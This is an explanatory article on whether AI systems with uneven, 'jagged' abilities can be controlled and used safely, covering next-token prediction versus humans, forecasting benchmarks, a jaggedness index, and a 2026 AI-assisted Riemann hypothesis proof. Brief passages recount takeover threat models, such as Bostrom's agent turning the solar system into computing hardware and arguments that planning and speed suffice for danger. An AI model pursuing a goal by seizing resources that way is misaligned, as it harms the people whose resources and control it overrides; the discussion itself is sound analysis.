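# Controllable superhuman AI: can a system beat people at some tasks, trail them at others, and be used safely across an economy?

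## The question and where it came from

Controllable superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that does better than people at some tasks and that the people responsible for it can still direct, limit, correct and stop. "Superhuman" here describes performance on a particular task, not a system as a whole, so a program can be superhuman at one task and useless at another.

AlphaGo is the simple case. DeepMind built it to play the board game Go, and in 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol. It cannot do anything else, such as play draughts or explain its moves in words.

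Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a stranger case. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces part of a letter in which Alpöge describes how he steered the work to a promising analogy and how Claude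 then "far outpaced" him near the end.

Four months earlier, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, had tested Claude Fable 5, a public version of Claude, on 85 picture puzzles. In one kind, the solver counts the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. In another, the solver follows a rope through all its crossings and reads off the labels on the way. Claude Fable 5 solved three puzzles. The best model in the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved nine. Three people who took the whole test averaged 96.1%.

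The proof came from an internal version of Claude and the puzzle score from a public one, so this comparison is between two closely related models. But the same pattern appears within a single model. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 92.5 on visual mathematics problems, where people scored 78.7, but 82.7 on counting things in pictures, where people scored 94.0.

Can people control AI systems that beat them at some tasks and trail them at others, and use those systems across a whole economy? AlphaGo seems easy to control because it only plays Go. A language model is harder to judge because people can ask it for almost anything, and it fails in places they wouldn't think to check.

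### How a language model is made

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) distinguishes ordinary programs, which are lists of instructions, from AI systems, which learn from data or experience to do a task without being told how. Almost all the important modern systems are neural networks, which are mathematical structures with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, developers run examples through the network, score the output, and use an algorithm to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The trained network works, but nobody can tell why by reading its weights.

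A language model is first trained to predict text. Software cuts a huge body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a passage, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average penalty. Weights that somehow encode the capital of Peru make the network better at predicting sentences about Peru, so training favours them, even though nobody sets out to teach the model geography at this stage.

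After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or finish a job, so developers train it further on tasks with rewards, using reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, a scorer rates them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the better ones more likely. The scorer may be a group of people who compare answers, or a second network that imitates their preferences. In mathematics and programming it can be ordinary software, because a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and code passes or fails its tests. Scoring with software takes few resources, so developers can run it millions of times.

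This may partly explain where models do best. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that training on automatically checkable tasks could make a model's abilities more uneven because it pushes hard toward particular goals. This explains the results in mathematics better than those on the rope puzzles. Zhang and colleagues generated each picture from a program that already held the correct answer, so a computer could score attempts at the puzzles just as easily. Perhaps developers had not trained models hard on that kind of visual task.

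The problem may instead be how images enter the model. An encoder converts the image once into a fixed sequence of visual tokens, and all later processing uses that sequence, whereas a person counting patches of grass keeps looking back at the picture. Zhang and colleagues designed their puzzles so that no single verbal description would contain enough information to solve them, and they attribute much of the failure to the lack of repeated looks at the image. More reasoning time barely helped. Coding agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs did better, scoring between 24.7% and 50.6%, though they often failed to detect when those programs had gone wrong.

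### Narrow or general-purpose, tool or agent

AlphaGo is a narrow system, meaning that its makers trained it for a single task and would have to retrain it for any other. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, is also narrow, and it far exceeds what a person can do by thinking. A language model is general-purpose, because people can use the same weights to draft a contract, find a bug and translate a letter. "General-purpose" describes how widely people can use a system, so a general-purpose system can still be mediocre at much of what they use it for.

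A model that is weak at a task can also be part of a larger system that is good at it. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk from about 2022, argues that a specialised system will usually beat a general one at its own task, because its designers can shape everything around one objective, but that a general system can recognise when a specialised one would help and call on it. For example, a language model that plays Go poorly can start up a Go program.

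Whether a system is a tool or an agent is separate from how general it is. A tool supplies an answer or carries out a bounded operation, and a person decides what happens next. An agent takes a series of actions in the world toward a goal, observes the results and reacts to them. Nintil calls a system that only answers an "oracle", and warns that people could turn oracles into agents without great difficulty. Developers later did roughly that by connecting models that had only answered questions to web browsers and command lines, and running them in a loop. The same weights can therefore serve as a tool in one office and as an agent in another, which complicates proposals like Aguirre's that society should build tool AI and stop there.

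### Moravec's paradox and the narrow champions

Long before language models, people had noticed that machines could do some things humans find hard but struggled with things humans find easy. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers reach adult level at intelligence tests or draughts fairly easily, while it is difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old child. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that seeing and walking evolved over many millions of years and run below awareness, so they feel effortless, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels like work. If that is right, how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

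The champion game-playing programs of the following decades closely fit the pattern. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a person moved the pieces for it, and AlphaGo needed someone to place its stones.

Moravec's pattern is still visible in current models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 wrong answers to intuitive picture questions, from 24 models, by cause. Perception accounts for 53% and faulty logic for 5%. Another 41% are failures to infer something the picture implies but doesn't show, such as an earlier event or a person's motive. In one example from *HumanSightBench* (2026), a head faces the viewer while the eyes look off to the left. GPT-6 Astra answered all three times that the gaze was toward the viewer.

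Moravec's paradox is of limited use, though, for predicting which tasks a given model will do badly. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, coped with complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, which people expect computers to do well. Models aren't uniformly weak at vision either. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgment, GPT-6 Astra was right on 94.2% of questions about relations such as which object is closer, compared with 87.2% for people. Its lead was larger, 85.6% to 71.3%, on questions that depend on a distance threshold, such as how many objects count as near. The margins are rough because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, but the paradox implies that people should do better than models at judging physical space.

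### When danger was supposed to begin

While every superhuman system was narrow, concerns about AI focused on a hypothetical machine. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) was about an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. In one of its scenarios, which Understanding AI describes, people ask an AI agent to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it converts the solar system into computing hardware to work on the proof.

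On this view, systems that beat people only at narrow tasks were harmless, a mind superior at everything would be dangerous, and there would presumably be some point in between at which to start worrying. Some sceptics accepted this framing and found it reassuring. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, whose argument Nintil discusses, held that no one brain or network could play perfect Go, come up with a funny story, bluff at poker and also plan world domination. On this argument, there is no danger because danger would require superiority at everything, which is impossible.

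Nintil argues that a system could be a serious threat without beating people at everything, just as one army can be stronger than another without being better in every respect. A system that cannot compose poetry, make bagels or fold clothes could still be dangerous if it had the abilities that matter in a contest over resources, such as planning, memory and speed. Being better at some tasks is not enough by itself, since chimpanzees may beat people at some short-term memory tasks and this has not helped them much.

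The argument correctly shows that a system with gaps in its abilities isn't necessarily harmless, but it would take further evidence to show that an actual system's mix of abilities is dangerous. Nintil's essay assumes a system with a destructive goal and no safeguards in order to see what it could do. The same essay judged that models like GPT-3 were most likely safe to scale up.

### The jagged frontier

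General-purpose language models then emerged that fit neither side's description. They were not narrow, but they were plainly not better than people at everything. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave this pattern its usual name, the "jagged technological frontier", in a study of management consultants who worked with a language model. The frontier is the boundary between the tasks that AI can do well and those it cannot. It is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it.

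Morris and colleagues add that jaggedness only makes sense relative to people, and describes how much a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. Individual people, and even the average person, are better at some things than at others. A system with the same pattern would count as smooth under this definition, whatever its overall level.

The foreignness matters because people constantly infer one ability from another. Someone who hires a mathematician, for example, assumes that the mathematician can count. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do such easy tasks. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and several models get it wrong. The researchers used only questions that at least one model had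 already got wrong, so the test exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks. Even so, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Occasional failures like these are harder for an employer to plan around than consistent ones, because frequent success encourages people to stop checking.

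### Control, the economy and time

"Can we use such systems safely?" runs together several questions that can have different answers.

Whether a system is controllable depends on both the system and the people in charge of it. The Riemann proof was a favourable case because independent software, Lean, could check the result and did so within a day, so nobody had to trust Claude. But according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. People can evidently control work they do not understand if they have a checker they trust. Most work in an economy, such as a hiring decision or a building plan, has no comparable checker.

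Whether an AI system is safe for the economy depends on how thousands of organisations use it. Each might be able to switch off its own system at any moment, but they might all depend on the same model, with the same gap in its abilities, or no longer be able to do the work without it. Conversely, a system that is hard to control may do little damage if nobody gives it access to anything important.

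It is also unclear whether the gaps will last, and any safety that rests on them will last only as long as they do. Understanding AI gives two readings of the Riemann proof. It may be a sign that general superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, is close. Or the skill behind it may not extend much beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, takes the proof as grave evidence. In remarks that thezvi quotes, he argues that the methods should carry over to anything that people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. He compares the result to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment, which is not yet weapons-grade but comes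 from a process that may continue.

Past forecasts don't help much in choosing between these readings. The mathematician Terence Tao speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

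## What "superhuman" means: the case of predicting the next word

Comparisons between AI and humans use very different groups of people. AlphaGo's opponent, Lee Sedol, was one of the best Go players in the world, while the average human score of 96.1% on the picture puzzles came from three test-takers. To check a claim that a system is superhuman, we need to know the task, the measure of success, the human baseline and the conditions under which both sides work. The baseline is the score that a particular group of people gets on the same measure. Experts and beginners score very differently, so a system can beat beginners and still trail experts.

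Predicting the next token shows how much these choices matter. Developers first train language models to do this, and few people have ever tried it.

### Two ways to score a prediction

GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At each point in a text, it gives each token a probability of coming next.

The simpler measure of success is top-1 accuracy, which is how often the predictor gives the highest probability to the token that comes next. Only the top-ranked token counts, so a predictor that gave the right token a 40% chance and another token 41% scores no better than one that gave the right token almost no chance.

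Perplexity takes account of the probability *p* that the predictor gave to the right token. It uses the training penalty, −log *p*, with base-2 logarithms, which give the answer in bits. If *L* is the average penalty over the whole text, then

perplexity = 2^*L*

Suppose a predictor gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that came next in a text. The penalties are 1, 2 and 3 bits, which average 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. A predictor that gave equal probability to four tokens each time, including the correct one, would get the same score. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

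Suppose a second predictor gave the same three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/1024. Its penalties are 1, 2 and 10 bits, and its perplexity is about 20. The two predictors could easily have the same top-1 accuracy, for example if both ranked the first token highest but not the other two. Their perplexities differ because the second predictor gave the third token a probability close to zero.

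### The guessing game

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with models on both measures. To measure accuracy, the researchers built a website where players guessed the next token in a random passage from a large collection of web pages, saw the right answer, and then guessed the one after it. Sixty people were paid $30 an hour to play, and they made 18,530 guesses. Some worked for or advised Redwood Research, the AI safety laboratory that ran the study, and the others came from a Facebook group. Players couldn't enter invisible tokens such as line breaks, so the researchers left those out.

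The players were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, did better than every player.

### Estimating a person's perplexity

Perplexity is much harder to measure in people, because nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for every word they read. Shlegeris and colleagues asked for comparisons instead, and worked backwards from the answers:

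1. The player reads the start of a web page and sees two candidates for the next token. One is the real one, and GPT-2 small, a version with 117 million weights, generated the other. The player says how likely it is that the first candidate is the real one, choosing from eleven values between 1% and 99%.
2. The researchers turn this answer into a ratio. Someone who gives one token 80% and the other 20% considers the first four times as likely.
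3. Because all the probabilities must add up to 1, the ratios are enough to recover the probability of the real token. Imagine a language with only three tokens, in which a player thinks the second token is twice as likely as the real one and the third is equally likely. Relative to the real token, the three have weights of 1, 2 and 1. These add up to 4, so the player's probability for the real token is 1/4.
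4. With a real vocabulary, this would take about 50,000 questions for each prompt. The researchers therefore asked only about tokens that GPT-2 small happened to generate, and divided each ratio by the probability that GPT-2 small gave the token. Tokens that rarely come up then count for more when they do, and the average is an estimate of the full sum. Statisticians call this importance sampling.
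5. The penalty for each prompt is −log₂ of the recovered probability. Averaging the penalties over 120 prompts gives *L*, and so the perplexity.

A player who knows that a model generated the decoy can look for signs of machine writing and ignore which token is likelier. To prevent this, the researchers weighted the points so that players would do best by stating how likely each token was in context. This works only if players understand the scoring, and some found it confusing. The researchers also assumed that everyone has the same expectations about a given prompt, which is clearly false but allowed them to pool the answers.

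Fifty-four people made 1,640 comparisons, and their estimated perplexity was worse than GPT-2 small's. Shlegeris and colleagues claim only that human perplexity is high, not that they know the precise figure. With so few samples, the method makes any predictor look better than it is, by up to 0.5 bits in their checks, but the difference between people and models was much larger than that. Other errors make the players look worse than they are. With eleven options, they could state probabilities only coarsely, and people are poor at judging whether something deserves 90% or 99%, even when they know the language well.

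An earlier, widely cited estimate had humans predicting better than GPT-3. In a 2020 presentation, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro put human perplexity at about 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5. The human figure came from a study in which people rated how human sentences looked. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings that some weak language models received and extended it far beyond them. Shlegeris and colleagues reject the figure for that reason, and they seem right to, since the people in the study weren't asked to predict words.

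They conclude that people are consistently worse at this task than fairly small models such as GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-2-large, although the only GPT-2 versions in their perplexity test were small and medium. All these models were old or modest even in 2022.

### Was it a fair contest?

AlphaGo's human opponents were the best of the millions who play Go and had devoted their lives to it, whereas nobody has devoted their life to guessing tokens. The use of tokens also favours the machine, since a person may think of the right word without knowing that the model's vocabulary splits it in two. Perhaps the brain also predicts words well automatically while reading, and the game tests only how well people can turn those predictions into deliberate guesses.

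Shlegeris and colleagues have partial answers. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models shrank considerably but did not close. They can't tell how much of this change came from removing awkward tokens, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do. They accept that some people might beat GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but think even the best players are very unlikely to beat much larger models.

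Five hours is very little compared with a Go professional's training, so this is weak evidence about how much practice helps. Dedicated players could plausibly catch up with the smallest models. They are less likely to catch up with GPT-3, which was right nearly twice as often as the humans.

Researchers can study how people predict words by timing their reading, without asking them to guess. People read predictable words faster, so researchers can check whether readers slow down at the words to which a model assigns low probability. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reviews this research. Until about 2022, language models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. Since then the relationship has reversed, because newer models predict text better than readers do and so explain their reading times less well.

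Oh and Linzen attribute this to memory. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model predicts "Tupelo", while many readers have never learned this or have forgotten it. A child hears or reads at most 100 million words by the age of 12, but Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion. Models can also access the exact wording of everything earlier in the text. When a passage repeats, they give the repeated words probabilities close to 1. People predict those words less accurately, and their reading doesn't speed up as much as it would if they remembered the passage word for word. Models trained on less text, or with less access to earlier words, match readers better.

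This evidence is mostly correlational, and Oh and Linzen call for controlled experiments. But it weakens the idea that people are excellent at predicting words and do badly only because the game is awkward. Readers never had to name a token or choose a percentage, and their reading times still suggest that they expect the actual next word less strongly than current models do.

### Why a superhuman predictor can write badly

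GPT-2 beat people at predicting text, but people write far more coherently, because the two tasks require different skills. After "She opened the door and saw", a writer needs one continuation that suits the story, while a predictor has to assign accurate probabilities to "a", "the", "her", "nothing" and thousands of other options. It does this better if it knows how often each one occurs in web text. Shlegeris and colleagues note that much of this knowledge is irrelevant to whether a passage makes sense.

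Averaging over tokens also hides failures. Most tokens follow from grammar or the last few words, so a model can predict nearly all of them well and still bring a dead character back to life on the next page. That mistake ruins the story but may involve only a handful of tokens.

Reasoning can also improve while prediction stays the same. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. OpenAI published its own figures with the proposal as logarithms of perplexity, so lower is still better. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and models began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics at around 0.76.

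But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figure barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from the training that follows text prediction and teaching models to reason at length before answering. In the list of limitations that Mint's *Explained* reproduces, Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

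Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the size of this effect for models whose weights anyone can download, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Among models that predict text equally well, newer ones score higher, and the scores rise about 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If that is right, about half of recent progress in these models would have happened without any improvement in prediction.

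OpenAI's figures also don't show whether its models are superhuman predictors, because no person took the test. The test text was a sample of the company's own code, so the scores can't be compared with the 2022 scores on web pages. Even on the same text, scores depend on how a model divides it into tokens. Longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions, which raises the perplexity per token even if the model is no worse. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4o divides text differently from GPT-4, and that OpenAI's published graph may not correct for this.

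### Forecasting real events

People do practise some kinds of prediction, such as forecasting elections, wars and interest rates. They compete in tournaments, and those who do best year after year, known as superforecasters, set a much harder baseline to beat than the players of a token game.

A common measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score. The forecaster gives an event a probability, and the score is the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster says 80% and the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25.

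The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. By then the best language models had overtaken the general public's median forecast, which a year earlier had ranked second only to the superforecasters. GPT-4.5 was therefore superhuman compared with the public but still worse than the best human forecasters.

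AI systems have since come close to the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's running test. Cassi AI's system, which ranked highest, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. These questions often call for judgment about one-off events, while the rest of the test uses data series such as share prices, where looking up past values helps a lot.

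Good Judgment, a company that provides forecasts by superforecasters and so has a stake in the result, disputed it in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores date from 2024, and that the institute had to extrapolate from them statistically to compare them with new systems. The superforecasters had also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. These are strong objections to the claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters at their best, but they don't show how a well-organised team would do on the same questions today.

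Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a crowd's estimate of its probability. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 ForecastBench entries and found none that demonstrably beat the price it had received, after allowing for the number of tests. Those entries included the superforecasters' median, so the result is awkward for both sides. The median and a Cassi system came closest to beating the price.

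The newest comparison uses fresh human forecasts and comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that regularly sets its professional forecasters against bots built around language models. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference well within the range of chance. The professionals had led by 8.9 to 20 points in four contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual people still held the top four places in the summer. The choice of bots matters as much as the choice of people, because a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals.

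AI systems have done better in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest. On 5 September 2026 an AI won for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

On ordinary questions, the best AI systems are about level with the best people and well ahead of most others. People may still lead on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* believed that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these, though they were waiting for a proper test.

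### The calculator and AlphaFold

A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, even compared with champions of mental calculation. But it would score zero in a contest where the sums were given on paper, because it can't read them. The comparison usually assumes that a person types in the numbers, much as language models receive text already divided into tokens.

Whether that is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. An accountant adding up a column doesn't care that the calculator had help, but someone who wants to know how close machines are to general human ability should, because the help covers the abilities the machine lacks. Superhuman skill at one task also implies little about other tasks. Calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades, but that isn't evidence of whether a machine can plan or write.

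AlphaFold, the protein program, raises a different difficulty, which is deciding which people to compare it with. Hardly anyone could work out a protein's shape by thought alone, so beating an unaided person means very little. Research groups with their own software are a more serious baseline, and AlphaFold clearly beat them in 2020 in a contest to predict structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published. Scientists who measure proteins in the laboratory would be a higher baseline still, but the contest could not show that AlphaFold was better than them, because it treated their measurements as the right answers.

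## Measuring an uneven profile of abilities

A Brier score covers only forecasting, and other tests have their own measures and human baselines. To measure how uneven a model's abilities are, or whether its successor's are less uneven, researchers need to put results from very different tests on one scale. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to do this in January 2026.

### An index of unevenness

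The method starts with a list of tasks but does not specify which list to use. One option is to borrow the ten to twenty broad abilities, such as memory and reasoning, that psychologists use to describe people. This keeps the list short, but a model that does well on a memory test may still be of little use in an office. Buyers would find a list of practical skills easier to understand, but official catalogues of work skills range from 232 entries to about 14,000, and any shortened version is partly arbitrary. A list could also be based on what people use AI for, but it would then change whenever the economy did.

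The researchers must also choose a human baseline, usually either ordinary adults or experts. They can then work out a z-score for each task:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here *x* is the model's score, μ is the average human score, and σ is the standard deviation of human scores, roughly how far a typical person's score is from the average. If human scores follow a bell curve, a model with a z-score of 1 does better than about 84% of people.

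Some z-scores would be very large, and on a task that nobody can do, σ would be zero and the z-score would be undefined. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the scores. In their example, scores above 3 count as 3 and scores below −3 count as −3.

The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of the model's clipped z-scores across all *N* tasks on the list, where z̄ is their average:

J = √[ Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / N ]

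*J* is 0 when the model is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task. The index therefore only makes sense alongside the average.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics contest for strong American school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from patterns of coloured squares.

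| Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, and the puzzle score is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02. The average is 0.49. Both scores are about 1.50 away from it, so *J* is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro has an average of 1.38 and a *J* of 0.91. It is better overall, and its profile is more even because it improved much more on the puzzles than on the mathematics.

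### What the index hides

Two tests are very little evidence about a general-purpose model, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method. With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores, and adding a third can change it substantially. If Gemini 3 Pro also took a rope-tracing test and scored two standard deviations below the average person, its index would rise from 0.91 to 1.76, and it would look more uneven than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the third test were instead another mathematics contest with the same result as AIME, the index would fall slightly, to 0.86. A company could therefore make its model look smoother by choosing tests that resemble each other.

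Clipping also hides differences among the highest scores. A pocket calculator gets the same 3 for arithmetic as a person who is better at it than 99.9% of others. The tests in this example set even lower limits. The maximum AIME score of 15 corresponds to a z-score of 2.50, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 corresponds to 1.57. A model with perfect scores on both would still have an index of 0.47, because people's scores are spread differently on the two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to the maximum in mathematics, so most of the room for improvement was in the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. This may partly explain why the index fell from 1.50 to 0.91.

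The example also mixes baselines, because the human mathematics scores come from students who had qualified for a selective contest and the human puzzle scores come from a more general group. If the baseline were all adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would presumably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and its index would be about 2.0.

Researchers could still usefully track the index over time if they fixed a long list of tasks, used one kind of baseline and kept replacing tests that had become too easy. But they would need to publish the full set of z-scores with it, since readers can't tell from an index of 1.50 whether a model is bad at puzzles or mathematics. Morris and colleagues call this set a jaggedness profile, and they hope it could also help to warn of dangerous abilities.

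### Four skills in place of one

Averaging scores creates a different problem when people and models take the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model. Most people score close to 100% on abstract visual puzzles but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, and many models do the opposite. A single ranking can't show that people are ahead of those models on the puzzles and behind them on the science questions.

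In late August 2026, researchers at an AI policy lab replaced the single number with four. In their statistical model, every test-taker, human or machine, has four abilities. Each benchmark has a difficulty, a weight for each ability, and a guessing floor, which is the score that random answers would get. In outline, the expected score is

g + (1 − g) × S(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d)

where the *a*s are the abilities, the *w*s are the weights, *d* is the difficulty and *g* is the guessing floor. *S* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the weighted abilities exactly match the difficulty. On an exam with four options per question, *g* is 0.25, so a test-taker at that point should score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%.

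The researchers used software to search for the abilities, weights and difficulties that would explain the known scores. The software returns a range of plausible values for each ability, which indicates how uncertain the estimate is. The calculation includes humans as nine tiers, from the average person to committees of experts. The four skills start without names, and the researchers named them later based on which benchmarks depended most on each.

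| Skill | Benchmarks that depend on it most | Best models in August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts | Level with domain experts by spring 2027 and past top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Science exams, hard mathematics problems | Probably above every human tier | Already there |
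| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as software projects | About level with skilled generalists | Past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | Older question sets | Below people, but no recent model has taken the tests | None |

The forecasts take the record-setting models on each skill and extend the recent rate of improvement in a straight line.

The data are thin, with scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and about six scores for an average test-taker. At first, the software found different sets of skills each time it ran. The researchers made the results stable by assuming that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. The second assumption is reasonable, but it builds some progress into the estimates that the researchers then use to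 forecast progress. They limit this problem by forecasting mostly from models with well-measured abilities.

Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently from the other six, and both placements explain the scores equally well. In the minority placement, the best models are still worse than the average person at visual puzzles but are about to pass every human tier on long tasks. Switching between the placements moves the forecast dates by a few months to several years. In both, models are strongest on the science questions and weaker on the puzzles, so that pattern is more reliable than the dates.

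The label "scientific knowledge and reasoning" also overstates what the exams measure. Every model since 2023 scores above every human tier on this skill, including models that nobody would have trusted to run an experiment. The exams reward recall across a whole field, but people specialise. On one set of chemistry questions, human experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. Skilled generalists scored 22% on a four-option science exam, where random guessing would average 25%.

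A more basic limitation is that the formula adds the four abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. In many real tasks, it can't. For example, an assistant who misreads the floor plan will order the wrong carpet, even if they know a lot of chemistry. The researchers tried a version that requires every skill at once, but the software's estimates did not converge.

### The peaks in late 2026

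Exam scores now understate what the best systems can do in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on roughly 370 problems. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that most of the results came from a single prompt. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI posted nothing for around nine in ten of them.

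OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project found in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. Readers must find any errors in the rest themselves.

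The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November was a greater achievement, but it shows what a mathematician and a model can do together, whereas most of OpenAI's results came from a model working almost alone. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks.

It has also been checked more thoroughly than most benchmark scores. Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask of any such proof, which Torres lists: whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the core of Lean. The Lean community's checks covered all four.

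The jaggedness index has no good way to record a result like this. No person had a recognised proof of the hypothesis, so the human average and standard deviation are both zero. The formula would divide by zero, and clipping would turn the answer into a 3. The nearest thing to a human baseline is a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI, which the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted on the same day. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

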